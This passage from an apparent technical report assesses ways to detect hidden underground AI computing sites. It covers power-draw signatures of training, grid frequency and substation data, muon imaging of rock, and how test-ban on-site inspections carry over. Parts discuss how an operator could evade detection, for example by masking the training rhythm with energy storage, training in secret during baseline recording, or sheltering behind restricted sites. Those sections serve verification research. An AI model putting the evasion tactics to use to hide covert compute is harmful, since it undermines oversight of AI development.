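The tracking is necessary because the rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. A test for a line at one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 59% once the rhythm drifted by 0.1 Hz. The tracker detected at least 96% at every drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second, which rules out ordinary billing meters. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a second removes most of the signal from a cycle of about that length.

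Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the work done per cycle worked well. The best version hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but after a day the tracker had caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In small-scale training, this method required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

These promising figures come entirely from simulated power data. The team used its own model of inference (running a finished AI model to answer requests), which nobody had checked against measured loads. The detector also responds to any load with a similar cycle. An evaluation job that repeats the same calculation could trigger it, and in one type of chip the power controller produces its own spectral line at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. A site that only runs inference would probably escape detection because it has no common rhythm.

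Energy storage is a more serious problem than irregular scheduling. To flatten a 22 MW swing that repeats every second, a store would need to absorb and release only about 1.4 kWh each cycle, roughly the capacity of three electric-bicycle batteries. The electronics would need to handle nearly 15 MW, which is expensive, but anyone who can excavate four halls could easily afford it. The equipment also has an innocent use. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) develops such smoothing to protect the grid. An inspector could still measure the swing with a second meter between the store and the computers, but would need access to the site.

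In principle a magnetometer could replace the meter, since the field around the supply cable rises and falls with the current. At 1 km, the balanced cable's field of 11 picoteslas would vary by about 2 picoteslas each second, forty times the sensor's noise in a 1 Hz band. Only a field trial could show whether other loads on the grid fluctuate less than that at the same rate. An unsmoothed training run should be much easier to measure from 100 m.

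Close access gives much stronger results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply of a single chip and recorded the current during permitted work (inference and idling). Software that had learned only from those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including disguised training. It detected all 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test, typically within 3 seconds. But if the operator secretly ran training while the inspector was recording the permitted work, the software could miss later training without any warning. Inspectors could use the method to monitor a declared site, but not to find a hidden one, because it requires access to the chips.

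A power reading also does not show how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, considered an operator who declares some work and secretly does more. The energy per calculation varies so much with number format and operating speed that, in the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. Letting the inspector rerun the declared work, along with other restrictions, lowered this to about 6%.

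### Reading a site from the grid

Since the mains frequency varies in step across a connected grid, a load change in one country is measurable at a wall socket in another. When a load disappears, the generators briefly produce too much power and speed up. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, give the initial rate as

rate of frequency change = ΔP × f ÷ (2 × H × S)

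Here ΔP is the lost load, f the normal frequency, S the combined rating of the generators, and H their inertia, expressed as the number of seconds their stored kinetic energy could supply that rating.

Grid frequency rises when large loads disconnect, as data centres in Northern Virginia have shown. In July 2024 a power line fault led many of them to switch to backup power at once, which removed about 1.5 GW of load from the grid, and the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. On 22 July 2026 a similar fault removed about 3.9 GW in two steps, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Ting Labs, which sells electrical sensors, says its 1.4 million devices recorded the 2026 disturbance across the whole eastern grid of North America.

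If these events are scaled down, the sudden loss of the reference facility would raise the frequency there by 2 or 3 thousandths of a hertz. Ordinary variation is several times larger, and a power station or a steelworks could cause the same step. With 500 GW of generators running and an inertia of 4 seconds, the rhythmic 22 MW swing from training would move the frequency by only about 30 millionths of a hertz, which is probably unmeasurable from a distance. A small national grid would respond more strongly, roughly in inverse proportion to its size.

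Instruments at a substation do much better. Utilities use phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current in precise synchrony, to watch for oscillations of roughly 0.1 to 2 Hz. According to NASPI, a North American group that promotes these devices, large AI sites may oscillate outside that range, but the once-a-second rhythm lies inside it. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (2026), by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes an example from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, in which power swings at a data centre's substation first looked like an instability after a line failure. Longer records showed a pattern that resembled the load itself switching up and down.

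Oscillations can have causes other than computing. Dominion also traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation in its grid to one data-centre campus among several served by the affected substations. Mughees and colleagues attribute it to the control system of backup power supplies or rectifiers, not to the software. They note that in May 2026 NERC, North America's grid reliability regulator, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such oscillations.

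Operators generally cannot tell from measurements on the shared grid which of several neighbouring sites is causing a power oscillation. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) proposes a method that relies on a sensor at each facility's grid connection. A state that hides a computing site to evade an agreement will normally control those sensors too, so an outsider would need the utility's data or a cooperative employee.

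## Imaging rock with cosmic-ray muons

Muons can reveal the rock missing from a site's halls even when switching off the power has removed its magnetic field. Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, hit the upper atmosphere and produce short-lived particles that decay into muons. *Discovery of a big void in Khufu's Pyramid* (Morishima, Kuno and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 10,000 muons cross each square metre of ground every minute. A searcher can work out how much rock lies in each direction by counting the muons that arrive underground from that direction.

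### How rock filters muons

A muon loses energy as it travels through rock and stops when it has none left. In granite it loses about 0.6 GeV per metre when its energy is 10 GeV, and about 0.74 GeV per metre at 100 GeV. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is the usual unit for particle energies.) Reichenbacher and de Jong (2007), in *Calculation of the Underground Muon Intensity Crouch Curve*, fitted a formula for the distance X that a muon of energy E travels on average:

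X = 2,298 × ln(0.00192 × E + 0.998)

Here E is in GeV and X is in metres of water equivalent, the thickness of water with the same mass as the rock. Granite is 2.7 times as dense as water, so 150 m of granite is equivalent to 405 m of water, and 400 m to 1,080 m. A muon needs about 101 GeV to cross 150 m of granite and 313 GeV to cross 400 m.

Few muons have that much energy. Bogdanova, Gavrilov and colleagues, in *Cosmic muon flux at shallow depths underground*, give a formula for the number of muons at each energy at sea level. For muons travelling straight down it is

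number per GeV = 18 ÷ (E + 145) × (E + 2.7)^(−2.7)

per square centimetre, per second and per steradian. A steradian is a unit of solid angle, and the whole sky covers about 6.3 of them. Adding up all the muons above 101 GeV gives 0.12 per square metre per second per steradian, compared with about 70 at the surface, so about one muon in 570 gets through 150 m of granite. Only about one in 7,800 gets through 400 m.

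Muons also become scarcer away from the vertical. Bogdanova and colleagues calculate that, down to at least 100 m of rock, the number of muons falls roughly as the square of the cosine of the angle from the vertical. At 60° it is about a quarter of the number arriving from overhead, and almost none arrive horizontally.

### From counts to a density map

A muon detector has several flat layers, one above another. Each layer records where a muon crossed it, and the line through those points gives the muon's direction. In *Imaging of underground cavities with cosmic-ray muons from observations at Mt. Echia*, Saracino, Amato and colleagues (2017) describe how they used muon directions to map the rock under a hill in Naples.

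They ran the same detector underground and under open sky, then divided the underground count by the open-sky count in each direction to get the share of muons that passed through the rock. They used an elevation map of the hill to find the thickness of rock in each direction and calculated the share expected if the rock were solid. Where the measured share exceeds the expected one, the muons have passed through less rock, or less dense rock, than assumed.

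The calculation needs the density of the rock, which Saracino and colleagues did not know in advance. They picked the directions with the fewest muons relative to expectation, assumed that these contained no cavities, and chose the density that made the measured and expected shares of muons equal there. This gave 1.71 tonnes per cubic metre, with an error of 2.5%. If a void filled the detector's whole view, the assumption would be wrong and the analyst would mistake the void for lighter rock.

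The map shows only the average density along each line, so a cavity just above the detector looks the same as an equally tall one near the surface. A second detector some distance away can tell them apart, because the directions from the two detectors cross at the cavity.

This technique, absorption imaging, suits targets from tens of metres to kilometres across. Scattering imaging, invented in 2003, measures how much each muon changes direction inside an object. Atoms with more protons deflect muons more, so the method can pick out uranium or lead in a closed container. It needs detectors on both sides of the object, and *Toward using cosmic rays to image cultural heritage objects* notes that this generally limits it to smaller objects than absorption imaging can handle.

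### Where the detector has to be

Muons come from above, so a detector can only image what is higher than itself. It has to go below a suspected hall or low down to one side, whereas a gravimeter can stand on the hill over it. The reference facility's floors are 157.5 m below level ground, so an inspector would need to put the detector in a borehole or another tunnel deeper than that.

A detector in a valley can image halls inside a mountain if they are well above it. But many mountain sites have adits that start near the valley floor and run almost level, so the halls are at about the detector's height. The only muons that could reveal them would be travelling horizontally, through the thickest part of the mountain. In that case, a deeper valley on the other side may offer a low enough position for the detector.

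Inspectors who already have access to part of a site are better placed, because they could put a detector in a declared tunnel to look for undeclared rooms above it. *3D Cosmic Ray Muon Tomography from an Underground Tunnel* (2017) reports the first experiment to reconstruct the overburden in three dimensions from underground positions. *Imaging a vertical shaft from a tunnel using muons* (Bonal, 2015) adds that analysts can fit one model to muon and gravity data together.

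### The time needed to see one hall

Suppose a detector of 1 square metre lies beneath 150 m of granite that may contain a hall 15 m high. The analyst divides the view into patches of 0.01 steradians, each about 5.7° on a side, which is 10 m across at a distance of 100 m. At 0.12 muons per second per steradian, about 105 muons a day (0.12 × 0.01 × 86,400) arrive through a patch with no hall. Where there is a hall, muons cross only 135 m of rock and need 91 GeV instead of 101, so 28% more arrive.

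Random scatter gives a count of N muons a standard deviation of √N, so a 28% excess reaches three standard deviations when 0.28 × √N = 3, or N = 117. Collecting that many muons takes little more than a day. The table shows the same calculation for 400 m.

| Granite on the line of sight | Energy needed | Muons per day in one patch | Excess due to a 15 m hall | Time to reach three standard deviations |
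|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 101 GeV | 105 | 28% | 1.1 days |
| 400 m | 313 GeV | 7.8 | 12% | 77 days |

The first row is fairly reliable. The surface spectrum that Reichenbacher and de Jong use gives a rate 10 to 20% higher, which would shorten the exposure by a few hours. The second row is less certain. *Muon-Induced Background Study for Underground Laboratories* fits a curve to measurements under 1 to 10 km of water equivalent, and 400 m of granite is just inside that range. The curve gives the same rate to within about 1%, but it falls more slowly with depth, so the hall's excess is only 9% and the exposure grows to about 150 days. An older calculation for mining, *Theoretical studies of in‐situ rock density determinations*, found that a 1% change in density changes the count by about 3%. This favours the shorter exposure, because the hall removes 3.75% of the rock on the line.

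A threshold of three standard deviations is weak for a whole map. A view extending 60° from the vertical contains about 314 patches, and on average 0.4 of them will cross the threshold by chance. But a hall 20 m wide seen from 50 m below would fill a strip about four patches across, which is very unlikely to appear by chance.

The predicted muon count also has to be accurate, because a 12% excess spread over the detector's entire view would be hard to distinguish from an error in the assumed muon spectrum or rock density. Analysts therefore look for excesses with sharp edges.

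### Results in pyramids and under Naples

In the 1960s the physicist Luis Alvarez put detectors beneath Khafre's pyramid, the second largest at Giza, to look for hidden chambers. He found none, and concluded that the part of the pyramid above the detectors held no unknown room the size of the King's Chamber in the neighbouring Great Pyramid. The result showed that the method could rule out a large void, which would also be useful to an inspector.

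The best-known discovery was made in the Great Pyramid. Morishima and colleagues placed photographic films in and next to the Queen's Chamber from December 2015, and recorded more muons than expected from a region above the Grand Gallery, the pyramid's largest known passage. They attributed the excess to a void, which they estimated to be more than 30 m long, with a cross-section similar to the gallery's, and between 40 and 50 m from the films. Two other teams then found the void with different kinds of detector. One of them detected it from outside the north face, which was possible because the void is well above ground level.

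Three instruments and three separate analyses agree, so a detector fault is very unlikely. The void's shape is much less certain. It could be one space or several, level or sloping. One team recorded for five months from a position where the new void overlapped with the Grand Gallery in the image, and had to move its instrument 2.9 m and start again. In 1986, another group drilled three holes in the same pyramid based on a gravity survey and found only sand.

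*Precise characterization of a corridor-shaped structure in Khufu's Pyramid* (Procureur, Morishima and colleagues, 2023) reports much more precise measurements of a smaller void behind the stone gables on the north face, a corridor about 9 m long and 2 m by 2 m in section. Two teams using different detectors put its width at 2.02 m and 1.87 m, each with an error of about 0.1 m or less. One team compared its recordings with six published formulas for the muon spectrum. Two formulas deviated significantly from the data, and even the best matched only to within 15% in the relevant directions. The corridor still showed up with all six because the excess of muons passing through it had clear edges. The measurements could have missed a continuation less than 1 m wide and high.

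The Naples survey is closer to an inspector's problem because its target was a hill full of old quarries and tunnels. Saracino and colleagues placed their detector in a cavity under about 40 m of soft volcanic rock. Known rooms about 4.5 m high were visible after a few hours. The team also found a hint of an unmapped cavity where geologists suspected one, but wanted recordings from other positions before claiming it. *Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography* (Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues, 2023) reports a previously unknown chamber at another site in the city, revealed after several weeks by detectors 18 m underground.

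| Target | Detector area | Exposure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Pyramid, large void | Films, up to 8 m² at a time | Many months, films replaced about every two | Void over 30 m long |
| Same void, from outside | Gas detectors, 0.5 m by 0.5 m each | Two months | Same void at 5.8 standard deviations |
| Great Pyramid, corridor, first detection | Three films | 67 days | Void at least 5 m long |
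| Great Pyramid, corridor, detailed study | Films and gas detectors | 79 to 272 days | 9 m by 2 m by 2 m |
| Mount Echia, Naples | About 1 m² | 26 days, 14 million muons | Known cavities and one possible new one |

The exposures don't apply directly to the reference facility. Mount Echia's 40 m of light rock is equivalent to 68 m of water, about a sixth of the mass above the reference halls. But the reference halls are much larger than anything in the table, and a searcher only wants to know whether they exist.

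### Boreholes

A borehole is the obvious way to get a detector under a site without using the owner's tunnels, and the US Army was interested early. The 1990 study *Feasibility of cosmic-ray muon intensity measurements for tunnel detection* identified the two difficulties as fitting the instrument into the hole and the long observation times when the tunnel's signal is weak.

The first difficulty has eased a lot. *A borehole muon detector with SiPM-on-tile technology* (Arratia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier designs, the first from 1981, and describes a new one. The new detector is 80 mm in diameter and 1.4 m long, so it fits a standard drill hole. Its 64 small tiles give off light when a muon passes. In simulations it measured a muon's angle from the vertical to within 1.5 to 4°, and its compass direction less precisely. So far the team has tested only a single tile in the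 laboratory, which detected over 96% of muons, and has not reported a borehole trial.

A narrow detector collects few muons. Each side of Arratia and colleagues' instrument is 5 cm wide and about 90 cm long, so its collecting area for muons arriving at 45° is only about 0.03 square metres. Suppose an inspector drills 70 m to one side of the nearest reference hall and lowers the detector to 220 m. Muons arriving at 45° through the hall cross 290 m of granite instead of 311 m, which increases their number by 21%. At about 0.6 muons a day in each patch, the detector needs about 11 months to detect this increase at three standard deviations. Ten units stacked in the same hole, as the design allows, would take about five weeks.

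The other three halls would be out of view from there. The next one is 62° from the vertical, just beyond the detector's 60° limit. A deeper hole would bring it into view, but fewer muons would get through the extra rock.

Shallow tunnels are better targets for this method. *Muon Tomography for Detection of Dynamic Border Tunnels* (2023) calculates that a single borehole detector works best at a depth of 40 to 60 m and has a range of almost 60 m. The detector is meant to catch a tunnel while it is being dug, before it crosses the border. If the range applies on both sides of the hole, 10 km of border would take about 85 holes, compared with about 500 for cross-borehole seismic surveys. These ranges are calculated, and the detector would miss a tunnel dug below it.

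### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent field trials have been modest. *First Demonstration of Underground Muon Imaging at an Archaeological Site* (2025) describes a detector placed in a rock-cut cistern in ancient Jerusalem, about 6 m deep, to measure the muon rate and the depth of ground above it in preparation for a second campaign under the City of David. *Towards Non-Invasive Sediment Monitoring Using Muography* (2025) reports a pilot run in a Shanghai road tunnel to monitor the sediment above it. *The ScIDEP Muon Radiography Project at the Egyptian Pyramid of Khafre* (2025) describes a return, with two new detectors, to the pyramid that Alvarez examined.

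*The muon collider* (2026), a review of a proposed particle accelerator, suggests replacing cosmic rays with an artificial muon beam aimed at an object with a detector behind it. This would shorten exposures and sharpen the image, but the object would have to be at or very close to the accelerator, so the method would not work for a hidden site.

### JASON's verdict

Happer and colleagues dismissed muons in a few lines. They concluded that Alvarez's work and earlier studies of neutrinos, which are even more penetrating, showed the "complete impracticality" of using either particle to sense underground structures. They added that there was no new evidence that muons were of any use for this.

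That is no longer generally true. Muon imaging has since revealed a corridor 2 m wide inside a pyramid and a buried chamber in Naples, and it detected known rooms under Mount Echia within hours. Detectors are now small enough to fit in a drill hole.

The verdict still looks right for the task JASON had in mind, examining facilities in hostile countries from a distance or in secret. Better electronics cannot increase the number of muons that get through the rock, so the only ways to shorten an exposure are a larger detector, a closer position or a thinner overburden. All of these require people and equipment next to the site for weeks or months, and usually a drilling rig.

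Muon imaging is impractical for wide-area search, because the 100 km by 100 km region would take about 260,000 holes. A detector 220 m down that sees out to 60° from the vertical covers halls at the reference depth within about 120 m of its hole. Covering a suspect square kilometre would therefore take about 27 holes, or 6 km of drilling. That is less than a third of the drilling the cross-borehole survey needs, but each detector might have to stay down for years to reveal halls at the edge of its view.

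## Geophysics in nuclear test-ban inspections

Teams using muon detectors, gravimeters and geophones must work on or near the suspected site, often for weeks. A foreign team can work there openly only if the state that controls the land has agreed. The most developed international procedure for such a search is the on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in which inspectors search part of a state's territory for signs of a nuclear explosion.

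The treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, is not in force. It has 188 signatories, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), but it cannot take effect until every state listed in its second annex ratifies it. The United States has never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the need for parity with the Americans. Nobody can request an inspection until the treaty takes effect. In the meantime, its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, trains inspectors, buys equipment and holds large rehearsals.

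### The legal limits

The CTBTO's monitoring network records seismic waves, sound in the sea, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and more than 90% of the network is ready. A state that suspects a test sends an inspection request to the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, giving the event's estimated place, depth and time, with margins of error.

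The treaty's protocol, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), sets the main limits:

- The inspection area must be in one piece, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 km across.
- The team can have at most 40 people in the country at a time, except during drilling.
- The inspection can last 60 days from its approval, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more.

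An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 council members within 96 hours of the request. The team must reach the country within six days of the request and start work within three days of arriving. If the council takes its full four days to decide, fieldwork may begin as late as five days after approval.

The team must send the council a progress report by day 25. The inspection, which needed 30 votes in favour to start, then continues unless a majority of the council (26 members) votes within 72 hours to stop it. If it continues, the team may use more techniques.

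| Period | Techniques the inspectors may use |
|---|---|
| Initial, up to day 25 | Position finding; visual observation, photography and infrared imaging; radiation measurements; samples of soil, water and air; passive seismic monitoring for aftershocks |
| Continuation, up to day 60 | All of the above, plus resonance seismometry, active seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical conductivity measurements |
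| Extension, up to 70 more days | Those of the above that the team named in its request for more time |
| After a separate majority vote | Drilling to obtain radioactive samples |

Resonance seismometry is the only method in the table not already covered. Inspectors record seismic waves from traffic, distant earthquakes or their own equipment, and look for places where a cavity vibrates at its natural frequency or changes the waves passing through it.

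The inspection team has a right to fly over the area for up to 12 hours, at up to 1,500 m, with binoculars, ordinary cameras and positioning equipment. At 60 metres a second, 12 hours is enough to cover the whole area in lines about 400 m apart. Further flights need the inspected state's agreement, and the team may carry infrared cameras, gamma-ray spectrometers or magnetometers only on those flights. Gravity gradiometers are not on the equipment list for either kind of flight.

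The inspected state can also protect places it says are unrelated to the inspection. It may declare restricted sites totalling up to 50 square kilometres, each no larger than 4 square kilometres and at least 20 m from the next. Inspectors can place instruments up to the boundary. If they credibly show that they need to go inside, the state must admit some of them on negotiated terms. The state may not use these rights to conceal a violation, but it makes the final decision on access.

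### Why aftershock monitoring comes first

An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity surrounded by shattered rock. The rock keeps settling afterwards, and each small slip causes a tremor that sensitive seismometers can record. These aftershocks quickly become rarer, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques*, so inspectors need to install a seismometer network early. After an earthquake, the number of aftershocks per day is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the main shock. If explosions follow the same rule, inspectors would record about three times as many aftershocks on the tenth day as on the thirtieth.

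The planned network has about 40 small arrays, each with four seismometers connected to one recorder. A wave reaches the four seismometers at slightly different times, which shows the direction it came from. The directions from several arrays cross near the source. Spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, the arrays would be about 5 km apart, and no point would be more than about 3.5 km from an array.

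Sampling for radioactive gases is just as urgent. Xenon-133, which a nuclear explosion produces directly, loses half its activity about every five days, so only about 2% is left after a month.

Aftershock monitoring also covers the whole area at once, while the later methods work on small patches. At the pace assumed earlier, with 50 stations a day spaced 50 m apart, a single gravimeter crew would cover less than 4 of the 1,000 square kilometres in the 32 days or so that remain after the council's decision to continue. *Current Status and Future Development of Geophysical Techniques for CTBT On-site Inspections* (2016) says that aftershock monitoring helps to narrow the search area and that most of the other geophysical techniques help to characterize the sites that remain.

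Inspectors also follow this order for a diplomatic reason. The treaty requires them to start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible, and seismometers in a field disturb the inspected state much less than a crew with a vibrating truck.

In the later surveys, inspectors can use shallow magnetic, radar and electrical methods to find the pipes, cables and metal borehole casing that a test leaves near the surface. They use gravity, deeper electrical and active seismic methods to look for the cavity itself or the broken rock around it.

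The cavity is hard to detect. In the CTBTO's example, a one-kiloton explosion 200 m down could leave a void about 17 m across, depending on the rock. In granite, about 7,000 tonnes of rock would be missing. By the formula for a compact void, this would weaken gravity at the surface by only 1.2 microgals, about a hundredth of the reference facility's effect. That is well below the 10 microgals that Happer and colleagues gave as the practical limit for a stationary gravimeter. If the roof of the cavity collapses, the void moves upwards and the signal grows, but inspectors could not count on that.

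### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first full rehearsal of a test-ban inspection took place over more than three weeks in 2008 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The organisers invented a state called Arcania, where a magnitude 4 tremor had coincided with an unexplained release of radioactive caesium. The inspection team had 49 members, with at most 40 in the field at a time, and had to search an area of 1,000 square kilometres, according to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)*.

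In the first phase the inspectors used visual observation, radiation measurements, sampling and aftershock monitoring. They found no clear sign of a recent explosion but picked out several areas for a closer look, and asked to continue. In the second phase they used these geophysical methods:

- ground-penetrating radar, to a depth of about 5 m
- magnetometers, both hand-held and hung below a helicopter, which covered most of the inspection area
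- electrodes in the ground, for depths of up to about 100 m
- artificially generated electromagnetic fields, for depths of 500 m and more

Matthew Purss, a geophysicist on the team, said that the others' findings helped to narrow down where these slow surveys should go.

The team found no evidence of a new explosion, and the data were consistent with an earthquake, as Arcania had claimed. There was no new cavity to find, so the exercise could show whether the inspectors would raise a false alarm but not whether they would miss a real test. They did detect underground changes from the Soviet tests, including changes in the groundwater, but this is only modest evidence for the methods because everyone knew the Soviet Union had tested bombs there.

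The exercise also showed which technologies most needed development. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, which the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California published afterwards, lists active seismic surveys, noble gas sampling, visual observation and infrared imaging.

### Jordan, 2014

The second exercise ran for five weeks near the Dead Sea, after four years of preparation. The CTBTO took 150 tonnes of equipment to Jordan, and the inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows, according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). Over 250 people from about 50 countries were involved, according to *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016). The limit of 40 inspectors still applied, so most of them were running the exercise, playing the inspected state or evaluating the result.

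Before fieldwork began, the team studied satellite images and archives of the area, which covered nearly 1,000 square kilometres. It then flew over the area, set up its seismic network, and sent people out to look at the ground and measure radiation. This reduced the search to more than 20 polygons (outlined patches of ground), which the inspectors examined in more detail. In one of them they found radionuclides (radioactive atoms) of the kinds a nuclear explosion produces. They brought geophysical instruments to that spot only after this find, and detected signs consistent with a recent underground explosion.

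The geophysical surveys therefore supported a conclusion that the radionuclides had already suggested. Their targets were also fairly easy. Nobody had set off an explosion, so the organisers modelled a triggering event to give the inspectors aftershocks to look for, and buried shallow objects such as pipes and borehole casings, according to Labak and colleagues. The team could also use airborne imaging to look for freshly exposed ground and imported materials. *On-site inspections* (Oleson, 2015) reports that the planners worked backwards from what a real test would look like to the monitoring network.

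Lassina Zerbo, who then led the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. The exercise could not show that, at least for geophysics, because the inspectors worked with simulated evidence and did not have to find a deep cavity for themselves. John Walker, who had played the head of the inspected state's team in 2008 and led the evaluation in 2014, was more measured, judging the exercise successful "on its own terms" and a clear improvement on 2008.

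### Trials over real cavities

The CTBTO has since tested its deeper methods over caves and tunnels of a more realistic size. In September 2022 a team worked in the Ybbstaler Alps in Austria, above a limestone cave system with voids 5 to 15 m across at depths of 40 to 350 m. Koivisto, Rowlands and colleagues describe surveys along three lines using active seismic, resonance, magnetic, gravity and electrical methods. It was the first field test of the CTBTO's new system for recording active seismic surveys. They think active seismic may give the sharpest results at depth of all these methods.

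In 2023 the team moved to less rugged terrain in England, above the Channel Tunnel, to look for its two rail tunnels, each 7.6 m in diameter and 90 m down in soft chalky rock. *2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques* (Gaya Pique, Motschka and colleagues, 2025) reports the non-seismic results. Electrical resistivity surveys showed the geology in detail at both sites and directly detected some of the shallow Alpine caves. The gravity anomalies were consistent with the positions of the rail tunnels.

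Both results fit the formulas used earlier. By the prospectors' rule, a void is detectable down to about three times its diameter, so a 15 m cave is detectable at 40 m but not at 100 m. A 7.6 m tunnel is detectable only to about 23 m, so the resistivity lines in England should not have shown the rail tunnels, and Gaya Pique and colleagues do not report that they did. Gravity works better for these tunnels. Assuming a chalk density of 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre and ignoring the linings, the two bores together weaken gravity by just under 30 microgals. That is about three times the practical limit for a stationary gravimeter and about a quarter of what the reference facility would produce.

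Gravity surveying was harder in the Alps. A long cave 10 m across would produce an anomaly of about 70 microgals at a depth of 40 m but only 8 at 350 m, and the steep terrain requires large corrections. Gaya Pique and colleagues claim a match with the targets only for the 2023 test.

The Channel Tunnel trial is the most useful of these for the reference facility. The bores are about 12 diameters deep, compared with 7.7 for the reference halls, and a gravimeter could still detect them on fairly gentle ground. But the team knew where the tunnels ran, as in most of the earlier tunnel tests. Gaya Pique and colleagues stress that the seismic and other methods complement each other, and they used the two tests to develop a new procedure for gravity surveys.

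Koivisto and colleagues modelled the magnetic fields of complicated buried objects, then measured magnetic fields in central Italy on the ground, just above it and from the air.

The latest field test before the third exercise took place in October 2025 at the Čachtice caves in western Slovakia. CTBTO's *Enhancing On-site Inspection Capabilities* describes how 13 experts from seven countries, six Slovak specialists and CTBTO staff spent two weeks surveying the cave system, which is more than 4 km long and up to 100 m deep. They ran four survey lines with active seismic, resonance and electrical methods. One of the electrical methods, new to the CTBTO's field teams, measures small natural voltages in the ground without passing current through it.

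The team also made the first trial of distributed acoustic sensing for on-site inspections. Using Chinese equipment and support, it laid fibre-optic cable along two 400 m lines beside ordinary seismic sensors for comparison. The CTBTO still wants to test how best to install the cable, how sensitive it is, and whether it can separate different types of seismic wave. The fieldwork was meant to improve procedures and collect data, and the CTBTO's account does not mention the instruments detecting any caves.

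### Namibia, 2026

The third large exercise was originally planned for Sri Lanka in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. It is now taking place in Namibia, from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, much the same as in Jordan. The team enters the country at Walvis Bay and is based in Swakopmund, on the coast of the Erongo region. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that it is searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites.

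In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, CTBTO head Robert Floyd said the organisers had placed physical evidence on the ground but no nuclear material. Summers's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* describes the landscape as varied, with many natural and man-made features that matter to inspectors. This variety could make it a better test of false alarms than open desert. The CTBTO had published no results from the exercise by early November.

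### What carries over to hidden compute

The general approach carries over well to the search for an underground computing site. Searchers would start with quick, unobtrusive methods across the whole area, pick out a few dozen places, and use slower instruments only there. But test-ban inspectors have a big advantage, because the monitoring network can estimate the time and place of an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A computing site causes no such event, so searchers would need other evidence to choose the 1,000 square kilometres.

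A computing site also causes no aftershocks and releases no radionuclides. In Jordan, radionuclides narrowed the search from more than 20 polygons to one. People searching for hidden compute would have no signal as specific, and a warm vent or a steady hum has many innocent causes.

Inspectors looking for a computing site would have more time, however. A test-ban team delayed by three weeks could miss many of the aftershocks, but a computing site that keeps running produces the same heat and vibration on day 50 as on day 5. The operator would have enough warning to switch it off, since the inspected state learns of a request within six hours. Keeping it off for a full inspection would mean up to 130 days without computing.

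Inspectors could use the same seismometers but would have to place them differently. A generous assumption is that the machines send one watt of vibration into granite at 30 Hz. At 3.5 km, the greatest distance from an array in the aftershock network, the formula from Happer and colleagues then gives a ground velocity between 0.0001 and 0.008 micrometres per second. Detection requires about 0.0005 micrometres per second even at a quiet site after an hour's recording, which would put much of the area out of range. If the 160 seismometers instead stood singly, 1,200 m apart and each with its own recorder, they would cover about 230 square kilometres at a time and the whole area in five moves.

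The equipment rules would need more changes. An infrared camera is one of the best instruments for finding a vent, but test-ban inspectors can fly one only if the inspected state agrees. Muon detectors are not on the protocol's list of techniques, and measuring the fields of power cables would count as "magnetic field mapping" only on a generous reading, if at all. Drilling is allowed only to collect radioactive samples, so inspectors could not drill to look for a hall. Inspectors who came across a secret data centre could not report it, because they may not document information that is clearly unrelated to a nuclear explosion.

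The restricted sites would be a serious loophole. If the reference facility lay under the centre of a square site 2 km on a side (4 square kilometres), a gravimeter at the nearest point of the boundary would be 1 km away and would measure an anomaly of less than 1 microgal. The inspectors would then have little evidence to persuade the state to let them in.

Test-ban inspectors normally have to wait for the continuation period before they can enter buildings, but from the start they may pass through a building that covers the entrance to a mine, a large cavern or another excavation. So a shed over a mine entrance would not keep them out for long unless the state had declared the place restricted. Once inside, they may still have to drill for radioactive samples to prove what happened there, whereas an inspector looking for computers could recognise a hall full of servers on sight.

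## United States military research on buried targets

Unlike test-ban inspectors, who work with a state's consent, American forces usually have to study foreign buried sites without it. Their open research deals with the harder problem of studying a site that no survey team can walk over. They publish little of what they learn, while the inspectors' organisation publishes accounts of its rehearsals.

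### From the Gulf War to a dedicated centre

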